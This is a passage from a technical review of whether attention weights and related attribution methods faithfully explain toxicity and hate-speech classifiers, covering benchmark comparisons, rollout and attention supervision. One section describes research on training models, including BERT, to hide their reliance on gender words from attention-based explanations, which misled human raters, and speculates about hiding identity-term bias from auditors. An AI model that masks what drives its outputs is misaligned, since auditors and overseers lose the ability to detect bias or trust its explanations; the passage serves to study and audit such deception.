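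Mathew and colleagues also warn that the best classifiers don't necessarily give the best explanations. Among their models trained only on labels, BERT is the most accurate by a wide margin and has the best token F1 and AUPRC, but the worst IoU F1. Their stronger example is a BERT trained on the human marks, which is the most accurate model overall, but its attention has a lower token F1 than ordinary BERT's.

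A model can also mislabel a single post even when its highlighted words overlap with the annotators'. One example combines Holocaust denial with a wish that Hitler had killed all Jews. The words that LIME picked out for BERT include several that the annotators had marked, but BERT labelled the post offensive instead of hate speech, so a moderator could agree with the highlights and still get the wrong label.

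Accuracy and plausibility sometimes rise together. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) compared BERT, RoBERTa and a RoBERTa with fairness-aware training on classifying posts as normal, offensive or hateful. The fairness-aware model was the most accurate, nearly nine percentage points ahead of BERT. Its explanations also matched human rationales best, and BERT's matched them worst, whether they were computed with integrated gradients or SHAP.

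The pattern may depend on the type of network. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) used eye tracking to record where 23 people looked while they read film plots and answered questions about them. Recurrent and convolutional networks did better at the same task when their attention was more like the readers'. XLNet, a transformer, did best, but its performance was not related to how closely its attention matched the readers'. Reading a plot to answer questions is a different task from judging an insult, so this is only indirect evidence about toxicity classifiers.

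### Misogyny detectors

The strongest criticism of attention comes from Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*. They trained one BERT classifier on 4,000 English tweets and another on 5,000 Italian ones. They then compared attention with four attribution methods: simple gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP, and sampling-and-occlusion (SOC), a form of input erasure. To test faithfulness, they deleted one token at a time and recorded the change in the predicted probability of misogyny.

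The English classifier wrongly called "You are a smart woman" misogynous. Deleting "woman" lowered the probability by 48 percentage points, while deleting any other word changed it by about one point at most. So there is little doubt about which word drove the prediction. The methods gave these scores, where a positive score pushes towards misogyny:

| Method | "smart" | "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.03 | 0.78 |
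| SOC | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Simple gradients | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.35 | −0.20 |

SHAP and SOC clearly identified the word. Simple gradients hardly distinguished it from "smart", and integrated gradients gave it a negative score. This poor result is surprising because integrated gradients was the best attribution method that Schouten and colleagues tested on familiar data. The method's scores can change with the neutral reference input it compares the post with, which may partly explain the result.

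The attention maps were inconsistent across heads and layers. One head in layer 3 put its weight on "a", another head in the same layer did not, and in layer 10 the weight was concentrated on "smart" and "woman". Attanasio and colleagues conclude that attention is neither plausible nor faithful. They discourage using it to explain BERT-based misogyny classifiers and recommend SHAP and SOC instead.

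They also measured how much each input word contributed to the vectors inside BERT. In the upper layers, "smart" and "woman" contributed strongly to the vector of every token in the sentence. High attention to "a" in a late layer could therefore be attention to information about "woman". This is direct evidence that information from different words mixes inside a classifier of abusive posts, which makes attention weights hard to assign to words.

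The evidence doesn't fully support this verdict. Attanasio and colleagues judged plausibility by their own expectations, without separate annotators, and judged attention by looking at maps for a handful of sentences. The four maps they print for this sentence come from layers 3 and 10, but attention-based rationale extraction usually averages the heads of the last layer, and they didn't score that average. Their examples show that an arbitrary head is a bad explanation, which few people would dispute, but they don't show how bad the usual average is.

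Even the recommended methods sometimes failed the deletion test. SHAP failed it, but SOC passed, on a vulgar word that the English classifier processed as two pieces. SHAP scored the first piece 0.52 and the second 0.28, but deleting the first lowered the probability by only 0.2 points, while deleting the second lowered it by 36.

### A different winner in Hinglish

Recent comparisons on HateXplain mostly score models that learned from human rationales, as Muscato and colleagues did. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, did this too, so their scores say little about an ordinary classifier. They do show how much the ranking of methods can depend on the data. The second dataset, BullySent, contains about 6,500 posts in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English common on Indian social media. The table gives token F1 for the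 highest-scoring words:

| Method | HateXplain | BullySent |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Gradient × input | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.45 |

Attention matched the human marks best by a wide margin on the English posts, as LIME did on the Hinglish ones. Each method had its own model, trained to bring that method's scores closer to the human marks, so the table partly reflects how well each method can be trained.

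LIME's result of 0.19 on HateXplain is suspiciously low. Qureshi and colleagues counted every word that any annotator had marked, and under that rule five random tokens would get about 0.25. Mathew and colleagues got 0.468 from LIME with a BERT that was not trained on those marks. Qureshi and colleagues limited LIME to 128 altered copies of each post to save time, which may have made its scores too noisy.

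Attention was the most plausible method on HateXplain, matching human rationales much better than integrated gradients did, but it was not the most faithful. Deleting the words that integrated gradients picked lowered the model's confidence by 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the words that attention picked.

### What people preferred

Overlap with marked words is an indirect test of plausibility. Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021), in *ToxCCIn*, asked people directly which of two explanations they found better. Their classifier assumes that a post is at least as toxic as its most toxic part. BERT gives each token a toxicity score, and the highest of these becomes the score of the post:

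$$\tilde{s} = \max(s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n)$$

The explanation is therefore part of the calculation and doesn't require attention weights. Xiang and colleagues trained the model on post labels and, for some posts, marked spans. They compared it with logistic regression, a simple model that gives every word or word pair a fixed weight. They chose this baseline over an attention-based model partly because researchers still disagreed about whether attention explains anything.

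The annotators saw the three highest-scoring words from each model for 637 posts, without knowing which model had picked them. They agreed in 78% of cases. Xiang and colleagues analysed only those cases, after dropping 22 posts that both annotators found non-toxic.

| Preferred explanation | Civil Comments | OLID (offensive web posts) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with the maximum rule | 59.4% | 41.6% | 53.7% |
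| Logistic regression | 26.5% | 18.8% | 24.0% |
| No preference | 14.2% | 39.6% | 22.3% |

People preferred the BERT model more than twice as often as logistic regression, which they preferred about a quarter of the time. Logistic regression tended to highlight more words, and in one post it highlighted "coward" and "clown", which BERT had missed.

The gap was much wider when Xiang and colleagues compared the two models' output with marked spans, with a character F1 of 0.784 for BERT and 0.120 for logistic regression. Half of the posts in that test were non-toxic. Logistic regression marks every word that adds to the toxicity score, so it probably marked something in most of the non-toxic posts and scored zero on them. In the user study, only each model's top three words mattered. A method that marks too many words can therefore have a very low F1 and still rank words in an order that people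 find reasonable.

The study didn't include an attention-based explanation, so it can't show how people would rate one. It does suggest that attention-based explanations should have to get higher user ratings than those from a simple word-weight model, but nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

### Where attention and people agree

Attention weights match human rationales best on single explicit insults. The attention layer that Salemi and colleagues used in the 2021 competition found most of the single-word spans. Single explicit insults are also the easiest cases for other methods. Xiang and colleagues found many posts with explicit slurs for which their two models explained the label equally well.

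Agreement gets worse when a post has several insults, perhaps because the classifier's prediction doesn't depend on all of them. Attanasio and colleagues tested a tweet with three offensive words, and both SHAP and SOC highlighted all three, as a person would. Deleting one lowered the predicted probability of misogyny by 13 points, but deleting either of the other two changed it by less than one point.

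The same attention layer did much worse on multi-word spans, recovering few of them in full, which fits the low IoU F1 scores on HateXplain. Other methods also have trouble with phrases. In one example, a common two-word swear phrase led the classifier to label a misogynous Italian sentence as not misogynous. Deleting the first word raised the predicted probability of misogyny by about 95 points, and deleting the second raised it by about 80, so the error depended on both words. Yet SHAP gave −0.69 to the first word and only −0.01 to the second.

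Compound slurs cause a similar problem inside a single word. Qureshi and colleagues found that attention and gradients often highlighted only fragments of these words, while LIME often missed parts of them. A highlighted fragment may help reveal an insult inside a longer word, but the highlight must be expanded to the whole word before it can match a human annotation.

No good evidence shows that attention matches human rationales for implicit hate, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. None of these studies scored attention separately on implicitly hateful posts. These posts often have no particular word for people to mark. Xiang and colleagues report that both of their models explained implicit toxicity poorly. Their examples, a negated statement and a toxic word with altered spelling, were still closer to open abuse than a sarcastic post with no offensive word.

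For identity terms, how well attention agrees with human rationales depends on the dataset and on whether the post is hateful. In hateful HateXplain posts, attention to the targeted group's name often counts as correct. Harmless posts have no human rationales to compare with, although a biased classifier does its harm by flagging these posts as toxic. In "You are a smart woman", the attention maps didn't consistently highlight the word that caused the error.

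Even when a model highlights the identity term, the highlight may not fully explain the prediction. Xiang and colleagues' model wrongly flagged the sentence "I have never seen a suspect identified as a 'brown' man", and it gave "brown" the highest score, 0.527. When they replaced "suspect" with other nouns, "brown" remained the highlighted word, but its score fell to 0.141 with "mom" and rose to 0.972 with "scammer". Much of the score came from a different word, so taking the maximum over tokens doesn't remove the problem of one token's score mixing in information from others.

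Attention and human rationales disagree most plainly on special tokens. Clark and colleagues found that BERT's separator token can take much of the attention, but annotators can't mark it as part of a rationale. Special tokens are easy to exclude, but punctuation is harder to deal with because a classifier may use it.

Herrewijnen and colleagues tested this on film reviews, not hate speech. They trained BERT on 500 reviews, half of which they altered so that sentences ended in exclamation marks if the review was positive and question marks if it was negative. When they swapped the two marks in the test reviews, BERT got every review wrong, so the punctuation had overridden the words. Its explanations nevertheless matched the words that people had marked at least as well as those of a BERT trained on 500 unaltered reviews. Attention had an AUC of 0.58 in the first model and 0.53 in the second,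 and SHAP had 0.55 and 0.53.

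## Experiments on whether attention shows what the classifier used

Explanations can match human rationales even when a classifier relies on punctuation, so a more direct test is to change the attention weights and see how the output changes. If a classifier flagged a post because of "idiot", and the weight on "idiot" reflects this, then moving that weight to other words should lower the score. Four well-known papers from 2019 report similar experiments. None used toxicity data and only one included a transformer, so their results apply to toxicity classifiers only by analogy.

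### Different weights, same output

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly tested BiLSTMs with pooling attention, the same basic design as the recurrent toxicity classifier. Seven of their datasets had two labels, such as whether a film review is positive or whether a tweet mentions a drug's side effects. The others covered question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different output.

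"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether attention agrees with other measures of a word's importance. It ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradients and by how much the output changed when each word was removed, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the two-label tasks, the average tau between attention and gradients was between 0.35 and 0.47, except in a newsgroup task, where it was 0.08 for one label and 0.13 for the other. A tau of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

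Tau rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 when Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple network that doesn't mix information between words. So most of the disagreement seems to come from the BiLSTM mixing that information. Tau also counts the order of unimportant words, which matters little if the aim is to find one insult. Jain and Wallace accept this, but point out that gradients and erasure agreed with each other much better, even though their rankings included the same unimportant words.

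They then changed the weights while keeping the states fixed. In one negative film review, the BiLSTM put most of its attention on "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01 (almost certainly negative). Moving the attention to "was" left the score at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, a search found very different weights that barely changed the output (by at most 0.01 in the two-label tasks).

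A little algebra shows how this can happen. When the final layer is linear, the classifier's output is

$$p = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i c_i\right), \qquad c_i = \theta \cdot h_i$$

where $\theta$ holds the final layer's learned numbers, $c_i$ is how strongly state $h_i$ would push towards "toxic" on its own, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The sum is a weighted average, so it can't be higher than the largest $c_i$ or lower than the smallest.

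In the earlier example, the tokens of "Youre an idiot." had weights of 0.12, 0.05, 0.80 and 0.03. If each state only has information about its own token, the values of $c_i$ might be −2, −2, 4 and −2. The output is then 0.94, and it falls to 0.22 if "Youre" and "idiot" swap weights. If the BiLSTM has instead spread information about the insult across the post, the values might be 2.7, 2.8, 2.9 and 2.7, and any set of weights then gives an output between 0.93 and 0.95. The insult caused the prediction in both cases, even though the weights barely affect the output in the second.

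Attention may be a better guide to what the classifier used on posts with an obvious insult than on film reviews, though nobody tested this in the 2019 papers. One of the tasks was to recognise diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, and when the model predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights did change the output substantially. Jain and Wallace suggest that this is because a few words are strong evidence of diabetes. Insults are similarly strong evidence of toxicity.

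### Removing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked the narrower question of whether the weights show which states matter to the layers after attention. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of film, product and business reviews, with five or ten possible labels. Some used recurrent encoders, others used convolutional encoders that mix only neighbouring words, and the rest had no encoder.

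In their main recurrent models, the last attention layer weighted whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing another sentence chosen at random. In one of the four datasets, removing the top sentence changed 9.2% of decisions, and removing the random one changed 1.8%. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the label. One reason is that several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic.

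They therefore also removed items one at a time, starting with the highest weight, until the label changed. If the weights ranked importance well, this should take few removals. They compared the attention ranking with one based on gradients, which measured how much a small change in each weight would affect the decision. For every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking took fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it took more. The attention ranking usually took fewer removals than a random order.

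The amount of mixing also affected these results. The recurrent models' decisions often stayed the same until a large share of the states were removed. Decisions changed sooner in models with convolutional encoders, and sooner still in models without an encoder. In models without an encoder, attention ranked importance about as well as gradients or better.

These results suggest that a word highlighted by attention in a recurrent classifier is only rough evidence of what drove the decision, and that gradients would often be better. The results don't rule out using attention to find insults.

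### Weights that a model could have learnt

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlation with gradients but objected to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with a component that was trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and chose new weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any single model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

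They proposed four tests and ran them on LSTM classifiers, using six of the same two-label datasets:

- Fix all weights to be equal, to see whether the model needs attention at all.
- Train the model again from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies anyway.
- Give the attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word without context, to see whether they help it classify.
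- Train a whole model to make the same predictions as the original with different attention.

Equal attention weights barely lowered F1 in the two news tasks, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks, arguing that attention can't explain a model that performs about as well without it. The same argument gives reason to doubt that attention explains the DeBERTa hate speech classifier, which became more accurate when its training spread attention almost evenly.

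Retraining showed that some variation in attention weights is normal. In the diabetes task, attention in texts without diabetes already differed a lot between ordinary models, so finding different weights there wasn't very informative. In a film-review task with short sentences, attention was surprisingly stable.

The table shows F1 for the LSTM with learned and equal weights, then for the simpler network with three different sets of weights.

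| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia type | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

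The alternative weights came from models trained with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here TVD measures how far the new model's predictions $\hat{y}_a$ are from the original's $\hat{y}_b$, KL measures how far their attention weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference in attention counts. On long film reviews, a model trained this way had clearly different attention from the original but an equally good F1 of 0.906. However, this training changed attention less than the separate searches for each text had suggested was possible. On three of the four tasks, the alternative weights were also poor guides for the simpler network.

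This last test gives more support for using attention to find offensive words than for using it to explain a decision. The LSTM's weights helped a network that sees words one at a time, so they must have favoured words that are informative on their own. In a toxicity classifier, many of those words would be insults. But the test doesn't show that the LSTM itself relied on them, since it could also have used information about them in other states.

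The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that very different attention weights can accompany nearly the same predictions, and they differ mainly on what counts as an explanation. A moderator who wants to know why the classifier flagged a harmless post needs the actual cause, so the stricter standard seems more appropriate. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a study that found attention consistent with other importance measures when a model compares two texts, but not faithful when it reads only one, as in toxicity classification.

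### Hiding a word that the model uses

Someone can also train a model to give misleading attention on purpose. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose a set of words to hide in each task and added a penalty for attention to them:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\left(1 - \alpha^{\top} m\right)$$

The vector $m$ has a 1 for each hidden word and a 0 for every other word, so $\alpha^{\top} m$ is the total attention on the hidden words. The penalty is $0.69\lambda$ if they get half the attention and $0.01\lambda$ if they get 1%.

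The classification tasks were telling physicians from surgeons in short biographies, identifying a person's gender, judging film reviews, and predicting university admission from reference letters. In the first two, the hidden words were gender words like "she" and "Mr". In the third, each text was a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the whole review was hidden. The models were a simple word-embedding model, a BiLSTM and BERT. Translation and similar tasks used other networks. The table shows accuracy and the share of attention on the hidden words, both in per cent. The BERT figures use the average over heads.

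| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Normal accuracy | Normal attention | Accuracy after hiding | Attention after hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | 0.01 |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | under 0.000001 |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8 | 100 | 80.8 | 99.9 | under 0.001 |
| Film reviews, BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 0.04 |
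| Film reviews, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.9 | under 0.01 |

BERT still classified 90.9% of the film reviews correctly while placing almost no attention on them. It must have been using the reviews, because the Wikipedia sentences contained no information about the films. The BiLSTM couldn't do this as well, possibly because it was too small to keep attention off the reviews' words and classify accurately at the same time.

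In the BiLSTM, information about the hidden words had moved into neighbouring states before the attention layer. When the researchers set the remaining attention on gender words to exactly zero, the model still identified over 99% of genders correctly. The simple embedding model couldn't move information this way. Instead, its vectors for the gender words had become much longer, so that even tiny weights on them had an effect. When those weights were set to zero, its accuracy fell to about 50%.

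The manipulated attention also misled people. Three graduate students looked at highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with manipulated attention, although both models used gender. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 versus 3.00 out of 4).

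A company could presumably do the same with words like "Muslim" or "gay" in a toxicity classifier. The highlights would then fall on insults while the classifier kept flagging harmless posts that mention a group. An auditor could catch this without looking at attention, by replacing the group's name and checking whether the score changes.

In the unmanipulated BiLSTM, gender words made up 6.5% of the biographies and received 50.3% of the attention, so attention did reveal a bias in that case. The experiment doesn't show that attention is misleading after ordinary training.

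### Weight and vector size in transformers

In a transformer, a large weight can have little effect even if nobody has manipulated it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite the output of an attention head for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ before the layer and $f$ is the transformation that the head applies to it. Token $j$ adds the vector $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ to the sum, so its contribution depends on the size of $f(x_j)$ as well as on the weight. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a vector of size 0.1 contributes a vector of size 0.05. One with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of size 1 contributes 0.2, four times as much. A map of attention weights would nevertheless highlight the first token.

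Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia and found that the separator token gets large attention weights but small vectors, so it contributes little. The rank correlation between weight and vector size was −0.69 for separators and −0.25 for commas and full stops. For ordinary words it was −0.06, so weight barely predicts vector size.

Common words also tended to have smaller vectors than rare ones. An insult is usually rarer than "the" or "you", so multiplying the weights by vector size might highlight insults better than the weights alone. This is a guess, because the study used BERT without training it on toxicity and didn't compare its results with human rationales. Even a large vector may not affect the toxicity score, because it may point in a direction that has no effect on the score or another vector may cancel it out.

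### Mixing across layers and attention rollout

By the last layer of BERT, the vector at the position of "you" may contain a lot of information about "idiot", so a large weight on "you" can mean the model is using the insult. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original words.

Each transformer layer adds the output of attention to the vector it received, so part of the old vector passes straight through. Rollout assumes that half of the new vector comes from attention and half from the old vector. With $W$ as a layer's attention table, averaged over heads, and $I$ as the table in which each token attends only to itself, the adjusted table is

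$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

For two layers, multiplying the tables gives the share of each original token in each final vector:

$$R = A_2 A_1$$

Take a post with only the tokens CLS, "you" and "idiot", and these invented attention weights:

| Row | CLS | you | idiot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, CLS | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Layer 1, "you" | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Layer 1, "idiot" | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Layer 2, CLS | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

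Judging by the last layer alone, "you" is far more important than "idiot". But in layer 1, the vector for "you" took 80% of its attention from "idiot". After the adjustment, the three rows of layer 1 are (0.70, 0.10, 0.20), (0, 0.60, 0.40) and (0, 0.10, 0.90), and the CLS row of layer 2 is (0.55, 0.35, 0.10). The share of "idiot" in the final CLS vector is therefore

$$0.55 \times 0.20 + 0.35 \times 0.40 + 0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.34$$

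The same calculation gives 0.275 for "you" and 0.385 for CLS. Without CLS, "idiot" has 55% of the remaining weight and "you" has 45%, whereas the raw weights of the last layer gave them 22% and 78%.

The result depends on the assumed half-and-half split. If nothing passed straight through, "idiot" would get 0.76 and "you" 0.20. Rollout ignores vector size, so a separator with a large weight looks important even if its vector is small. It also doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the score.

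Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with a blank token and measured the effect on the output. These effects had a correlation of 0.29 with raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 with rollout.

Rollout's gain over raw attention almost disappeared in a sentiment classifier, which is closer to a toxicity classifier. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout, both too low to be much use. This test used only 100 texts. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also criticises the tests for lacking a benchmark whose right answers are independent of the model, and for comparing rollout only with raw attention.

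A later comparison with human rationales was even less encouraging. Ferreira and colleagues trained a model related to BERT on film reviews, without showing it which words people had marked. The table gives each method's AUC for ranking the marked words on the development set, where 50 is chance.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 27.9 |
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 |
| Gradient × input | 50.7 |
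| DecompX | 57.5 |
| ALTI | 59.0 |

ALTI and DecompX track how vectors combine across all the layers, as well as the attention weights. Rollout also covers all the layers, but it did worse than the top layer alone and far worse than chance. Covering all the layers evidently isn't enough if the calculation leaves out much of what happens in them.

### Why BERT's attention found fewer toxic words than a BiLSTM's

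On ToxicSpans, BERT classified toxicity better than the BiLSTM, but its attention was worse at finding toxic words, scoring 49.1 against the BiLSTM's 57.7. Pavlopoulos and colleagues reported this gap but didn't test what caused it. The explanations below are therefore hypotheses, although other experiments are relevant to some of them.

The low score is probably due more to BERT's attention than to the classifier as a whole. When Schouten and colleagues applied four other attribution methods to one BERT toxicity classifier, F1 on the competition's posts ranged from 33.7 to 57.6, so a poor method can miss what a good classifier has learned. These scores aren't directly comparable with BERT's 49.1, which came from different test posts.

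Mixing is the most obvious explanation, because the BiLSTM's attention comes after a much shallower network than BERT's last layer does. The closest test is by Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*. They studied BiLSTMs on HateXplain, restaurant reviews and sentence pairs, and concluded that deep contextualisation makes attention less plausible. They think this helps explain why their methods for improving attention hardly carry over to transformers. In preliminary tests on BERT-like models, they found little reason to expect plausible explanations from any single layer or head.

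But mixing can't be the only explanation, because the attention layer that Salemi and colleagues put on top of a frozen BERT also received vectors from a deep network and still found many of the toxic words.

The difference may come from how much each classifier depends on its attention weights. In the BiLSTM and in the new layer on the frozen BERT, everything that reaches the output passes through one set of attention weights, so training should favor putting weight on informative states. In an ordinary BERT classifier, the CLS vector has already collected information in eleven layers, and much of it passes straight through the twelfth, so the last layer's attention could be fairly uninformative without harming the classification. This seems the most likely main cause because it also explains why the frozen BERT did well. A test would be to set the last layer's attention to equal weights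 in the ToxicSpans classifier and see whether its AUC falls.

Separator tokens may have added to the problem by taking attention weight away from the words. Unlike the other classifier, the BiLSTM was trained with a regression objective on graded toxicity scores, which may have taught it more about how offensive particular words are.

On HateXplain, however, BERT's attention had a higher token F1 than a recurrent network's. That test didn't need a tuned cut-off, so BERT's poor result on ToxicSpans may be due to the cut-off as well as the architecture. Running attention, rollout and integrated gradients on the same BERT and the same ToxicSpans posts would help to separate these causes, but nobody seems to have done this.

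### Attention as an explanation in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use attention as an explanation, usually with more caution. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and highlights the sentences with the most attention. The paper cites the 2019 exchange and treats attention as a partial explanation. It then tests whether removing the highlighted sentences changes the predictions, much like the comprehensiveness test.

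*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout, studying the patterns it produces in transformers that predict numerical values. The paper uses "influence" and "information flow" only to describe what rollout calculates, not exactly how the model's internal vectors develop. This is a weaker claim than saying rollout shows which words caused an output.

The same question applies to larger language models, because platforms can ask them to judge posts too. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why a language model sometimes uses a word after being told not to. It measured attention at the point where the model chooses its next word, averaged over heads. In the hardest cases, attention was nearly the same whether the model failed or succeeded. The forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the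 words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. The paper warns that attention weights show where information is routed, not whether the model uses it. Averaging could have hidden a difference in a few heads, so the result is evidence against relying on average attention, but not against every use of the weights.

In most large language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so words near the beginning have more chances to receive weight. Abnar and Zuidema warned in 2020 that this biases rollout towards the start of a text, and recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. Without that correction, an insult at the end of a post could look less important than the same insult at the beginning.

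Most of these problems are specific to attention, and other attribution methods avoid at least some of them. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already exist. In the Chinese toxic-span comparison, gradient saliency was also fast and matched the human marks better than attention did, so speed may not be a reason to prefer attention.

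## Training attention to follow human rationales

If attention doesn't fall on the words that people mark, one remedy is to train it to. Attention supervision, also called attention regularisation, penalises a model for choosing the wrong label and for attending to the wrong words:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ measures how far the attention weights are from the human marks, and $\lambda$ sets how much $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ counts. With $\lambda = 0$, the model is an ordinary classifier. Training needs marked posts, but afterwards the model highlights words in new posts with no extra work.

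Supporters of training attention on human rationales hope it will produce more plausible highlights and make the classifier rely on the right words, which should reduce bias and improve performance on unfamiliar posts. But this training requires marked words, and the main attraction of attention was that it didn't need them. HateXplain has roughly 9,000 training posts with marked words, enough to train a sequence labeller instead. Supervised attention therefore has to show something a sequence labeller can't, which is which words the classifier based its label on.

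### From marks to a training target

Attention weights add up to 1, so human marks, which are zeros and ones, must be converted before they can serve as targets. The simplest conversion, which Ferreira and colleagues used, divides each mark by the number of marked words. If annotators marked "stupid" and "clown" in "You are a stupid clown", each of those two words gets a target of 0.5.

The alternative is a softmax with a temperature $\tau$:

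$$t_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(r_j/\tau)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the mark on word $i$ and $t_i$ is its target. With $\tau = 1$, each insult gets only 0.32 and each of the other words gets 0.12. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.2 gives the insults 0.495 each and leaves almost nothing for the rest.

Mathew and colleagues applied the softmax to the average of the annotators' marks and tuned the temperature on validation data. A low temperature magnifies the effect of disagreement. If one of three annotators leaves "stupid" unmarked, its average is 0.67, and with $\tau = 0.2$ its target drops from 0.495 to 0.16. Normal posts have no marks, so every token in a normal post got the same target.

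The next step is to compare the target with the model's attention. These attention weights are invented:

| | You | are | a | stupid | clown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Attention early in training | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Attention later | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Mathew and colleagues used cross-entropy, $-\sum_i t_i \ln a_i$, for the attention loss. It is 1.64 for the early weights and 0.82 for the later ones, and its lowest possible value here is 0.69. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the classification loss is only 0.11. The attention loss would be much larger even with $\lambda = 1$, and Mathew and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100.

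The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the size of the loss it multiplies. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore rescaled the attention loss so that both parts of the total loss started at the same size. For BERT on HateXplain, the scaling factor was 265 for KL divergence and more than six million for mean squared error.

Nguyen and colleagues couldn't get direct supervision of the softmax weights to work in their BiLSTMs, so they supervised the scores behind the weights. They used a sigmoid function to turn each score into a number between 0 and 1. These numbers don't have to add up to 1, so "stupid" and "clown" can both get close to 1 to match the human marks. The classifier still used the ordinary softmax weights. On HateXplain, this method made attention more plausible without hurting classification.

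### Which heads to supervise

Training attention in BERT also requires choosing which of its 144 heads to supervise. Mathew and colleagues supervised the attention from the CLS token in the last layer, and Herrewijnen and colleagues supervised the average of that layer's heads. Eilertsen and colleagues supervised a single head in the ninth of the twelve layers, leaving the other 143 unsupervised.

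Eilertsen and colleagues repeated their experiment with every other head in that layer, and with the average head of each layer in the upper half of BERT. Token F1 was always between 0.64 and 0.66. They see this as a sign of robustness. It also suggests that almost any head in the upper half can learn to attend to the words people mark, whether or not the label depends on that head.

### HateXplain's rationale-trained models

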